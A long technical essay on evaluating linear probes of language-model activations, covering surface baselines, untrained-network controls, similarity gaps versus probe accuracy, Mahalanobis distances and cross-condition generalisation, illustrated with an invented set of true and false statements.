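*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) checks probes for unsafe prompts by comparing them with four classifiers that use only the prompt's text. The first is logistic regression on word counts, with less weight given to words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), trained with the same folds as the probe. The second adds pairs of adjacent words, the third uses sequences of three to five characters, and the fourth uses only the prompt's length. The probe has to beat the best of the four.

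The surface baseline often takes up most of the distance between chance and the probe, as in the emotion results from *From Encoding to Generation*:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing among ten emotions | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Best linear probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

The best probe's accuracy is 53.6 points above chance and 9 points above that of the word-count baseline. Only the 9-point gap is evidence that the layer carries information beyond the word counts. A tie would not have shown that the model lacks a representation of emotion, because a model could represent an emotion even when the words also reveal it.

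*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied a strict version of this test to probes that predict, before a model starts answering a question, whether its answer will be correct. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the strongest of four baselines by only 2.4 points, which was within the variation between folds. One baseline also took as input whether the question was well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training data ended. The probe did better at distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers, beating the baselines by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei warns that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because it takes the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. This difference alone could produce a lead of a point or two.

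Items with deliberately misleading wording are a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and a classifier based on word counts scored 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading cues, they scored 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe's lead grew from about 11 points to 22, so it must be using something that word counts miss. But its accuracy also fell by about 34 points, so it probably relies on wording too, unless these requests are harder for other reasons.

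*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that a transferred probe reached an AUC of 0.97 for sentiment, compared with 0.83 for word counts. It attributes this large gap to word counts failing on phrases such as "not bad". But the baseline included pairs of adjacent words, so it could learn "not bad" as a unit. Sarcasm and negations further from the word they affect are more plausible reasons for the gap.

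Word-count classifiers also need a lot of training data. In the same paper, their AUC for toxic language was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. With 64 training statements, most place names would appear only once or twice, so a word-count classifier could learn almost nothing about them. The probe, however, uses activations from a model already trained on vast amounts of text. Beating word counts on a dataset this small is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

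### Excess separability

Subtracting a surface baseline from the probe's accuracy gives what Braun calls excess separability. Braun shows that testing whether this difference is above zero, the obvious way to use the baseline, can give badly wrong results.

The paper is about benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A probe is meant to distinguish suspect texts from reference texts that are supposedly absent from that data. The baseline classifier uses four kinds of input: averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple features such as length and the share of digits, and the likelihoods that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

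On WikiMIA, a common dataset for testing contamination detectors, this baseline reaches an accuracy of 0.855 using nothing from the tested model except its token embeddings. The two groups of texts come from different periods and therefore differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe's success on this dataset is weak evidence of what a model remembers. On two parts of the Pile, a training corpus with a held-out portion from the same sources, the baseline's accuracy is between 0.49 and 0.52.

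Braun then simulated activations with no contamination and tested whether the largest excess at any layer was above chance. The test gave a false positive in 3% of runs with 96 baseline features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the test less reliable because, with the same number of items, a classifier learns less about each feature. The baseline's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, so the probe's apparent advantage grew.

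The proposed solution is to compare layers with each other. If each layer $\ell$ has a weight $w_\ell$ and the weights add up to zero, the baseline $B$ cancels out of the weighted sum of the accuracies $A_\ell$:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell(A_\ell-B)=\sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

The test now looks for a particular rise or fall in accuracy across layers. Surface cues can also produce this pattern, so Braun estimates their effect with a placebo and subtracts it. For the placebo, Braun trains probes to separate two halves of the reference texts that differ in wording. On real models, placebo accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, so assuming it was constant would have been a serious mistake.

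In simulations, the corrected test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one or two accuracy points. It did less well on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on part of a benchmark. One of four comparisons was significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, and it came from the model trained on the questions 7 times, not the one trained on them 50 times. The placebo is itself an estimate that depends on a random split. After Braun allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and he reported no detection.

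Few people with 80 statements will want to run this whole procedure. They can learn more from the false positives, which show that it's better to choose a small set of surface features in advance and that beating a huge, poorly trained baseline by a few points shouldn't count as a discovery.

### A judge that reads only the text

A language model that reads the text can be a stronger baseline than word counts, since it needs no training on the dataset. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a forum post, used one to test whether a model's internal states reveal more than its text does about how it is processing something. The author had Llama 3.2 3B write in five styles and trained a classifier on measurements of its internal computation. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to identify the styles from the text alone.

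In the second of three runs, the classifier scored 93% and the judge 91%, so nearly everything the classifier had found was visible in the text. The exception was "deliberative" writing, where the classifier scored 87% and the judge 60%. These percentages are consistent with 13 and 9 correct answers out of 15. A difference of four texts is weak evidence that the classifier found something the text doesn't show, especially when the category is singled out for having the largest gap of the five.

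The third run required identical-looking prose in every style. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 70%, and word counts scored within two points of that. For "Socratic" writing, the classifier scored about 65%, word counts 45% and the judge 28%. For "contrastive" writing, word counts scored 95% and the classifier 60%, because of words like "however". The author then compared the two again on topics outside the training data, after passing both kinds of features through a small neural network. The internal features scored 78% and word counts 14%. Guessing among five styles would score 20%, so the 14% looks more like overfitting than evidence that the text contains no information about style.

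A judge of this kind would be no use for the 80 statements. A good language model can name the capital of Kenya and would label nearly every statement correctly, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the probe was relying on superficial cues.

### If the false statements contain more negations

Suppose 28 of the 40 false statements contain the word "not" ("Nairobi is not the capital of Kenya"), but only 8 of the 40 true ones do ("Seven times eight is not fifty-four"). The rule "answer false if the statement contains 'not', and true otherwise" gets 28 false and 32 true statements right, which is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The rule uses no geography or arithmetic.

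A standard word-count baseline might miss much of this because TF-IDF gives less weight to common words, and "not" appears in 36 of the 80 statements. Testing suspicious features directly, one at a time, is better.

The probe gets 72 statements right and the rule gets 60, but the most informative statements are the 20 that break the rule. Suppose the probe gets 16 of those right and misses 4 of the other 60. The probe and the rule then disagree on 20 statements, the 16 and the 4, and the probe is right on the 16. Twenty coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 1% of the time, so the probe is probably using more than the word "not".

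She can also compute the probe's AUC separately for statements with and without "not". A probe that detected only that word would average 0.5 in each group. Or she can change the permutation test to shuffle labels only among statements that share a topic and either all contain "not" or all lack it. The shuffled labels then keep their correlation with negation, so a probe that detects negation may score well above 50% on them. The accuracy on the real labels has to be higher than that score.

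Rewriting the statements is better than any of these corrections. With ten statements for each combination of topic, truth and negation, the rule scores exactly 50%.

### Untrained networks

The activations of an untrained network still depend on the text. Its embeddings give each token a random vector, so a probe on the average of these vectors works much like a word-count classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT model predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with better than trivial cross-validated accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the people's emotions.

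Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network gives a useful baseline, which can change the conclusion. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a network trained to design molecules predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.581, and the difference was smaller than the variation between random starts. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something, but these probes didn't detect it.

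Comparing a trained network with only one untrained copy isn't enough. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of electrical brain activity, found that scores from two random initialisations differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. A trained network may therefore beat a single random copy by 0.03 only because that copy happened to score low.

The comparison with a random network also depends on which parts of that network are random. When Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's parameters, the accuracy of logistic regression on parts of speech fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. Hewitt and Liang found a much smaller gap, with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network. But their untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors, which probably explains much of its accuracy. The gap in selectivity was larger, at 31.4 for ELMo's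 second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests also randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained network, to find out where and when a result arises.

### Familiar statements

Suppose the researcher has balanced the negations, and every surface baseline scores about 50%, as do probes on ten untrained copies of the network. If the probe on the trained network still scores 90%, this is good evidence that training gave the network information that separates her true statements from her false ones, but that information need not be about truth.

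"Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" appears in far more text than "Mombasa is the capital of Kenya", so the probe might be detecting how familiar a statement is. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier or an untrained network can't rule this out, because the classifier can't learn familiarity from 64 statements and the untrained network hasn't been trained on any text. Braun acknowledges more generally that outperforming a declared set of text features doesn't rule out every other feature, so researchers should publish the set and let others add to it.

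She could add another language model's likelihoods to the baseline, as Braun does. But a good model's likelihoods also reflect which statements are true, so this baseline might hide the effect she is looking for. She would learn more by testing the probe on new statements whose truth and familiarity don't match, such as obscure truths and popular misconceptions. If the probe labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true and a correct statement about an obscure capital as false, it is probably responding to familiarity.

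## When the similarity gap and the probe disagree

Suppose the researcher has ruled out luck, memorisation and surface cues. Her probe still labels 72 of the 80 invented statements correctly, but d over the 3,160 pairs is only 0.1. Both numbers can be right. Every direction in activation space contributes to a cosine, and the directions in which the activations vary most contribute most. A probe can give those directions no weight. If truth accounts for only a little of the variation, it will hardly affect the cosines, but a probe with enough training data can still detect it.

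In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify strings of zeros and ones in two independent ways, by an easy (linear) feature and by a hard (highly nonlinear) one. It classified new inputs correctly in both ways. In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. Both features were linearly decodable from that layer, because the output step is a linear classifier.

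After centring, a category's similarity gap is about twice its share of the activations' squared length, so the gap is about 1.0 for the easy feature and 0.1 for the hard one. But the cosine between two inputs is higher or lower by about 0.5 depending on whether they have the same value of the easy feature. The standard deviation of the cosines is therefore at least 0.5, and d for the hard feature can't be much above 0.2. Someone with only the cosines would conclude that the network barely represents the hard feature, even though the network computes that feature perfectly.

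The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports the original experiments. It also speculates that if brains have the same bias, their most interesting signals may lie in low-variance components that similarity analyses tend to neglect.

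### Accuracy and d in a simple model

A simple model shows how large the disagreement can get. Assume the activations are centred and the two categories are equally common, with means on opposite sides of the centre. Each activation is its category's mean plus normally distributed noise, which is independent between statements and has a standard deviation of 1 in each of $D$ directions. The two means are $\Delta$ noise standard deviations apart.

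The best possible probe uses only the direction that connects the means and puts its boundary halfway between them. It misclassifies a statement when noise in that direction moves it more than $\Delta/2$ towards the other mean, so its accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, whatever $D$ is.

For the similarity gap, it is easier to work with the inner product of two centred activations, which is their cosine before dividing by their lengths. With many noisy directions the lengths are nearly equal, so dividing by them changes d very little. The inner product averages $\Delta^2/4$ for two statements of the same category and $-\Delta^2/4$ for a mixed pair, a difference of $\Delta^2/2$. Its variance has two parts. Multiplying one statement's noise by the other's adds 1 for each direction, or $D$ in total, and multiplying the noise by the means adds $\Delta^2/2$. Therefore

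$$d=\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{D+\Delta^2/2}}$$

A real probe has to find its direction from training data. With $n$ training statements per category, the difference of the two training means is the true difference plus an error with variance $2/n$ in every direction. The squared length of the probe's weights is then about $\Delta^2+2D/n$. A new statement scores $\Delta^2/2$ on the correct side of the boundary on average, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weights. Ignoring a small error in the boundary's position, the accuracy is about

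$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta/2}{\sqrt{1+\frac{2D}{n\Delta^2}}}\right)$$

Take $\Delta=4$ and $n=32$, the number of statements per category in each training set of the five-fold example.

| | $D=64$ | $D=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 96% | 69% |
| d over pairs | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Same-category pair is the more alike | 75% | 54% |

Adding noisy directions lowers both d and the probe's accuracy, although the categories are just as separable in principle. Training the probe in the right-hand column on about 360 statements per category would raise its accuracy to 90%. But d would stay at 0.12, because it describes individual pairs, and adding statements doesn't make any pair less noisy.

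A probe can have mediocre accuracy even when the representation separates the classes well. Fan and Fan proved in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that errors in estimated means can accumulate over many features until a classifier does no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. They recommend selecting a subset of important features first. In cross-validation, a researcher has to make this selection separately on the training data for each fold.

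A d of 0.12 and an accuracy of 69% are about equally strong evidence here that the category makes *some* difference, although they seem to disagree. With 3,160 pairs, a d of 0.12 is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. An accuracy of 69% means about 55 correct answers out of 80, which is 3.4 standard deviations above guessing. A permutation test would probably detect the category with either measure.

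### One direction with 100 times the variance

If one direction unrelated to the category has a variance of 100 instead of 1 in the $D=64$ example, the product of two statements' noise in that direction has a variance of 10,000. The other 63 directions together add only 63. This one direction reduces d from 0.94 to 0.08.

The best possible accuracy is still 97.7%, because the best probe gives this direction no weight. The difference-of-means probe has no way to discount the direction, along which its training means are especially inaccurate and new statements vary especially widely. Its accuracy therefore drops from 96% to about 71% on average and depends heavily on the training set. A linear discriminant would give the direction little weight and do much better. So two probes can disagree on the same activations for the same reason that a probe and the cosines do.

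Scaling each of the 4,096 numbers to the same standard deviation removes the problem only if the noisy direction coincides with one of those numbers. If that direction combines thousands of them, scaling barely affects it. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that such combinations matter in language models. They predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another, using a cosine between probe directions that accounts for the activations' covariance. On a set of general language benchmarks, this cosine explained 94% of the variation in AUC with the full covariance matrix, and 0.2% with only the variance of each number.

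### Effective dimension

Real activations have neither 4,096 equally noisy directions nor just one that dominates. A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, which *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) computes for each class of images:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio is $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of one category's activations along the $k$-th principal direction. It is 64 when 64 directions have equal variance, and 2.6 when one of them has 100 times the variance of each of the others.

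That last change lowered both d and the effective dimension, whereas going from 64 to 4,096 directions lowered d and raised the effective dimension. The missing quantity is the total noise. If $T$ is the sum of the $\lambda_k$ and $\delta$ is the plain distance between the two means, then, leaving out the smaller term in the variance,

$$d\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}}}{T}$$

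When total noise is fixed, d increases with effective dimension. The right-hand column of the table has a low d because its 4,096 directions contain 64 times as much total noise as the 64 directions. If that smaller total were spread over 4,096 directions, d would be about 7.5 and the probe would make almost no mistakes.

This explains why some papers describe high dimension as an advantage. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reviews a formula for how well a difference-of-means classifier separates two new kinds of object from only a few photographs of each. All distances in the formula are relative to the overall size of each category's cloud, and in those terms more dimensions mean fewer errors. The prediction closely matched an image network's errors on pairs of object categories with one, two or five examples.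 *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* derives a formula in which effective dimension and the number of training items appear only as a product, so doubling either one reduces the error equally if everything else in the formula is fixed. Neither result contradicts the table, which holds different things constant.

Estimating the effective dimension from 80 statements is unreliable. After subtracting the two category means, the activations span at most 78 directions, so the participation ratio can't exceed 78 even if the network's noise spans thousands of directions.

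The assumption of normal noise seems fairly safe for scores along a single direction. Ying and colleagues measured the scores of each class along their probes' directions and found skewness within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases. The other assumptions are less safe. The noise may be larger for one category, or the category may show more clearly in some statements than in others. The noise also isn't independent across statements, since two statements about geography share part of it. The formulas are a good guide to whether a change in the activations raises or lowers each number, but they aren't reliable enough to convert a published d into a probe accuracy.

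### Distances that account for the noise

The quantity $\Delta$ has a name for activations with unequal noise too. The Mahalanobis distance between the two category means is

$$\Delta=\sqrt{(\mu_T-\mu_F)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_F)}$$

with the same $\Sigma$ as in the linear discriminant. The distance gives the separation in noise standard deviations along the direction in which that separation is largest. An irrelevant direction with 100 times the variance leaves it unchanged. Another way to compute it is to whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that the noise is equal in all directions and uncorrelated, and then to measure ordinary distance. After such a transformation, as Schütt and colleagues explain, the distances capture what is available to any linear decoder. This makes the Mahalanobis distance a bridge between similarity and decoding. With normal noise and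 equal covariances, the best accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ and the best AUC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$.

Noise in the estimated means inflates the distance, just as it inflates d along a fitted direction. In the model with 4,096 directions and 40 statements per category, the true squared distance is 16, but computing it from the estimated means gives about 221.

Estimating $\Sigma$ from too little data inflates the distance further, which probably affected Ying and colleagues' results. They report distances between 22 and 2,725 for their tasks, which include guessing the gender of Twitter users. Even a distance of 22 would mean that a probe essentially never makes a mistake. Data piling is a more likely explanation for distances this large, because they computed them on the training data, with at most about 4,000 items per task, and their largest model's activations have 8,192 dimensions. They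 measured the AUCs on separate data, so the correlation between AUC and their cosine still holds, but their explanation for it relies on the distances being large.

A cross-validated version removes the bias from the means. The researcher splits the statements into two halves, computes the difference between the true and the false mean in each, and combines the two:

$$\hat\Delta^2=(\mu_T-\mu_F)_{1}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_F)_{2}$$

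The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. If there is no true difference, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero (*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*), so about half of them are negative. A negative squared distance means that the two halves disagree about the direction of the difference, not that there is a bug.

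The similarity gap is nearly the same quantity. For the 80 statements, twice the gap in inner products is exactly a cross-validated squared distance without the $\Sigma^{-1}$. Leaving out each statement's product with itself serves the same purpose as the split. If the researcher whitens the activations first, twice the gap estimates the squared Mahalanobis distance. The disagreement with the probe therefore comes from computing the gap on unwhitened activations and dividing it by the standard deviation of single pairs.

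Using all pairs is also more precise than using a single split. In the model with 4,096 directions, both methods give 16, but the standard error is 6.6 with one split into halves and 4.9 with all pairs. Caplette and Lippé (2026) likewise obtained a more reliable estimate in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* by rewriting the cross-validated distance as a sum of distances between parts of the data.

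An estimate of 16 with that standard error implies a best possible accuracy between about 89% and 99%. So the researcher could use the same 80 statements that gave her a 69% probe to infer that a much better probe exists. This assumes she knows $\Sigma$, which she can't determine from 80 statements. She could estimate it from many thousands of other statements, if they vary in the same ways as hers. Or she could regularise her estimate by mixing it with a simpler matrix, as *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) recommends for brain data. The more she relies on the simpler matrix, the less she can infer from the result about the best possible accuracy.

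Like d′ along a direction, distances are useful when accuracy has reached its ceiling. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* added cross-validated Mahalanobis distances because a classifier identified which finger a person was moving from their brain activity with almost 100% accuracy.

### Thirty characters in three chat models

Sun and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when three chat models played 30 characters. Each character consisted of a system prompt and a short backstory, and the characters differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Each model played every character in four conversations on each of five topics, for a total of 600 conversations per model with 15 replies in each. Sun and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token before a reply, then trained on half of the conversations and tested on the other half.

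They used the linear probe to find the ten directions that best distinguish the characters, then repeated the search for similar activations using only those directions. For comparison, they did the same with the ten leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The values are AUCs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
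| Ten most similar activations by cosine | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| The same, within the probe's ten directions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| The same, within ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The comparison between the first two rows probably understates the cosines slightly. With ten neighbours, at least 20 of the 30 characters score exactly zero for any activation, and so many ties probably lower the AUC. The last three rows use the same scoring. Restricting the cosines to the probe's directions closed 59% to 69% of the gap with the probe, while restricting them to the principal components made them worse. This is good evidence that the characters differ mostly in directions with modest variance.

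A single dominant direction doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Removing up to 25 leading principal components left the cosine results about the same or slightly worse, and centring changed them by less than 0.005. The models seem closer to the case with thousands of moderately noisy directions.

It is less clear what the probe detected. Each character has one fixed system prompt and backstory, which appear in both the training and test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the individual texts, as in *The System Prompt Illusion*. The comparison between the methods is still valid because the cosines could also reflect these texts. But both methods may be measuring which prompt a conversation started with.

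Testing for more than that would require several wordings of each character, with some held out from training. The existing data would be enough for the broader attributes. Sun and colleagues also trained probes for five emotions, with about six characters per emotion, and those probes could succeed by identifying the character and mapping it to its emotion. Holding out whole characters would prevent this.

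Repeated wording might also explain why the pattern disappears for sentiment in single sentences, the study's most surprising result. Sun and colleagues ran the same analysis on 1,000 sentences with five grades of sentiment. Using the probe's directions changed the cosine AUC by -0.024, +0.013 and -0.063 in the three models, compared with gains of about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15 for the characters' five emotions. No sentence appears twice in that dataset, so a probe can't use repeated sentences to predict the label.

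The amount of data also matters. The analysis of emotions used about 9,000 activations. When Sun and colleagues cut them to about 1,000, the gains fell to 0.08, 0.05 and 0.08. When they tried to identify the 30 characters from only the 600 first-turn activations, two of the three models showed no gain. As the simple model predicts, a probe's directions are unreliable when it has few examples per category. Sample size can't explain the whole contrast, because the emotions still showed a gain with about 1,000 activations. But I hesitate to treat dialogue itself as the cause, since the dialogues and sentences also differ in their prompts, their length and how often the same text recurs.

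### A large gap from the wrong variable

The opposite disagreement, a clear similarity gap with a probe at chance, is harder to produce. If every activation is scaled to length 1, twice the gap in cosines is a cross-validated squared distance between the two categories' mean activations. So if the true gap is above zero, the means differ, and a linear probe on the scaled activations could beat chance with enough data. If the probe stays at chance, either the gap is probably a fluke or the probe has too little training data.

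A more common problem is a real gap with the wrong cause. Suppose the direction with 100 times the variance is the statement's topic. Geography lies 10 noise standard deviations to one side and arithmetic 10 to the other, with 64 noisy directions as before. Now consider two versions of the invented dataset:

| | Topics balanced, truth represented | Topics unbalanced, truth not represented |
|---|---|---|
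| True statements about geography | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| False statements about geography | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| d for true and false | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Best possible accuracy | 97.7% | 75% |

In the second version, the activations contain no information about truth beyond what can be inferred from the topic. Labeling every geography statement true and every arithmetic statement false gets 60 of the 80 right. Yet d is six times as large as in the first version, so ranking the two datasets by d would put the wrong one first.

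Both problems can occur together. If truth is represented and the topics are unbalanced, a good probe scores at least 97.7% and d is about 0.6. Only about 14% of the similarity gap comes from truth. The rest comes from topic, which adds little to the probe's accuracy, so the two numbers support each other less than they appear to.

Subtracting each topic's mean fixes both versions in the table. In the first, d rises from 0.08 to 0.94, and in the second it falls to about zero. If topics are unbalanced, it is better to subtract the midpoint between each topic's true and false means, as with categories of different sizes. For a probe, it is better to compute that midpoint inside each training fold.

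Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, did something similar with recordings of electrical brain activity. The nuisance was each person's identity, which a probe could predict from a single trial with 0.96 accuracy. They shifted every person's data to a common centre, and the probe's accuracy fell to 0.054, close to the 0.053 expected from guessing among 19 people. The distances between different imagined movements within each person stayed the same, apart from rounding. A theorem guarantees this for the main distance they used, and a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance gave nearly the same result.

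They could do this because they knew who produced each recording. The researcher knows each statement's topic but not how familiar the statement is to the model, and whitening the activations won't remove a difference in familiarity.

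## Testing whether the information is organised

Suppose the researcher has balanced the topics, and her probe still labels 72 of the 80 invented statements correctly. The probe may be combining one rule for geography with another for arithmetic. To show that the layer encodes truth in the same direction for both, she has to separate the topics. She can train a probe on one topic and test it on the other, or compare the direction from false to true in one topic with the direction in the other.

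### Four conditions as a square or a tetrahedron

The statements fall into four conditions of 20 statements each: true geography, false geography, true arithmetic and false arithmetic. Averaging the activations in each condition gives four points. The table gives two arrangements of these points, using three perpendicular directions as axes.

| Condition | Truth | Topic | Third direction, square | Third direction, tetrahedron |
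|---|---|---|---|---|
| True geography | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False geography | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| True arithmetic | 1 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| False arithmetic | -1 | -1 | 0 | 1 |

In the tetrahedron, the third number is the product of the other two, and each point is equally far from the other three.

A probe trained on all 80 statements can use the truth direction and ignore the rest. If the noise is small, it makes no mistakes in either arrangement, so ordinary cross-validated accuracy is the same for both.

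A probe trained only on geography can distinguish the square from the tetrahedron. In the square, the direction from false to true geography is (2, 0, 0). True arithmetic statements score 2 along it and false ones score -2, so the probe works for arithmetic too. In the tetrahedron, the direction is (2, 0, 2), because the third number rises with the truth number within geography. Within arithmetic, the third number falls as the truth number rises, so true statements score 2 - 2 = 0 and false ones score -2 + 2 = 0. Both groups lie on the probe's decision boundary, and it is right half the time.

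The similarity gap over all pairs misses the difference as well. These are the gaps in inner products:

| Pairs | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Within a topic | 2 | 4 |
| From different topics | 2 | 0 |
| All | about 2 | about 2 |

A researcher who already has the table of similarities can test whether truth has the same direction in both topics by computing a second gap over the 1,600 pairs that join a geography statement to an arithmetic one. Half of those pairs share a label. If the direction is the same, the two statements in these pairs will have more similar representations, on average, than those in the other half.

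### Defining CCGP and the parallelism score

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced two measures of this kind of organisation. One is cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), the accuracy of a probe in conditions it never saw in training. For truth across topics, the researcher computes it like this:

1. Train a truth probe on the 40 geography statements.
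2. Test it on the 40 arithmetic statements.
3. Train on arithmetic and test on geography.
4. Average the two accuracies.

The other measure is the parallelism score, which requires no classifier:

1. Average the activations in each of the four conditions.
2. Within each topic, subtract the false mean from the true mean.
3. Compute the cosine between the two resulting directions.

The score is 1 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron. If the third direction is half as strong as the truth direction, the score is 0.6.

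Bernardi and colleagues had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each split, they trained a classifier on three conditions from each side, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged its accuracy over all 16 choices of training conditions. For the parallelism score, they paired each condition on one side with one on the other, which gave four directions, and averaged the six cosines between them. They tried all 24 pairings and kept the highest score, to avoid assuming which pairing was right.

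Neither rule works well with four conditions. Averaging over every choice would include training a probe to separate true geography from false arithmetic, which differ in both truth and topic. Keeping the best-scoring pairing inflates the score by chance. The researcher knows that the statements in each natural pair share a topic, so she can fix both choices in advance.

The two measures are closely related. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions, the true and false means are $\Delta$ noise standard deviations apart in both topics, and the topics differ only at right angles to the truth directions. With plenty of training data, a difference-of-means probe then transfers with accuracy

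$$\Phi\left(\frac{P\,\Delta}{2}\right)$$

where $P$ is the parallelism score. With $\Delta=4$, accuracy is 97.7% within a topic. Across topics it is 97.7% for a score of 1, 88% for 0.6, 66% for 0.2 and 12% for -0.6.

An accuracy of 12% means that the direction is informative but reversed. For example, *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. Its accuracy was 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen. Both values were far from those produced with shuffled labels.

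Researchers used cross-condition tests before the tests had that name. In *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) recorded the brain activity of 15 people who looked at 48 photographs of small and large spaces. They measured whether the activity clustered by size. They also trained classifiers to identify size from the activity for cluttered scenes, and tested them on uncluttered ones. The photographs balanced size, clutter, contrast and brightness against each other, as the invented example does with topic and truth.

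### What counts as chance

A test for transfer has to distinguish a shared direction from the alternative, that truth is decodable in both topics but along unrelated directions. Shuffling the labels of all 80 statements can't do this, because it also destroys the information within each topic. Bernardi and colleagues instead compared CCGP with a geometric random model. They moved the cloud of points for each condition to a random position, kept the overall variance between conditions the same, and recomputed CCGP many times.

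With only two topics, a high score can be due to chance. If the activations have an effective dimension of 10, two unrelated directions have a cosine above 0.5 about 6% of the time. Eight topics with ten statements each would give 28 pairs of directions to compare, though each direction would be noisier. The researcher could then train a probe on seven topics and test it on the eighth, which is closer to what people mean by a general representation of truth.

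### Monkeys and handwritten digits

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys doing a task with two hidden contexts. A monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The context changed without warning, and the correct action for every image then reversed.

After an image appeared, a classifier could decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before an image, decoding accuracy was similar, but CCGP was about 80%. Decoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases. A measure of clustering would have found context organised only in the hippocampus, whereas CCGP and the parallelism score found it organised in all three areas before the image.

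A small artificial network learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In its last hidden layer, a linear classifier could decode all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two divisions the network had learned to report had a cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) clearly above the random model. This is the best demonstration that the measures work, because it was known in advance which divisions should stand out.

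The link to behaviour is less clear. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three brain areas, by 0.107, 0.069 and 0.065. Decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but these falls were not significant, and the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP. These data therefore don't show that CCGP follows behaviour more closely than decoding accuracy does.

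### Noise makes parallel directions look unrelated

A low parallelism score can result from noise in small samples, a problem that affects much of the literature on truth. In the earlier model with 4,096 noisy directions and a distance of 4 between the true and false means, the true score is 1 if the four conditions form a perfect square. With 20 statements per condition, the squared length of each estimated direction is about 426, of which only 16 comes from truth. The noise in the two topics is unrelated, so on average it adds nothing to the dot product of the two directions. The expected score is therefore about 16/426, or 0.04.

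With 64 noisy directions, it is about 0.71. In both cases, a researcher could mistake a lack of data for a lack of organisation.

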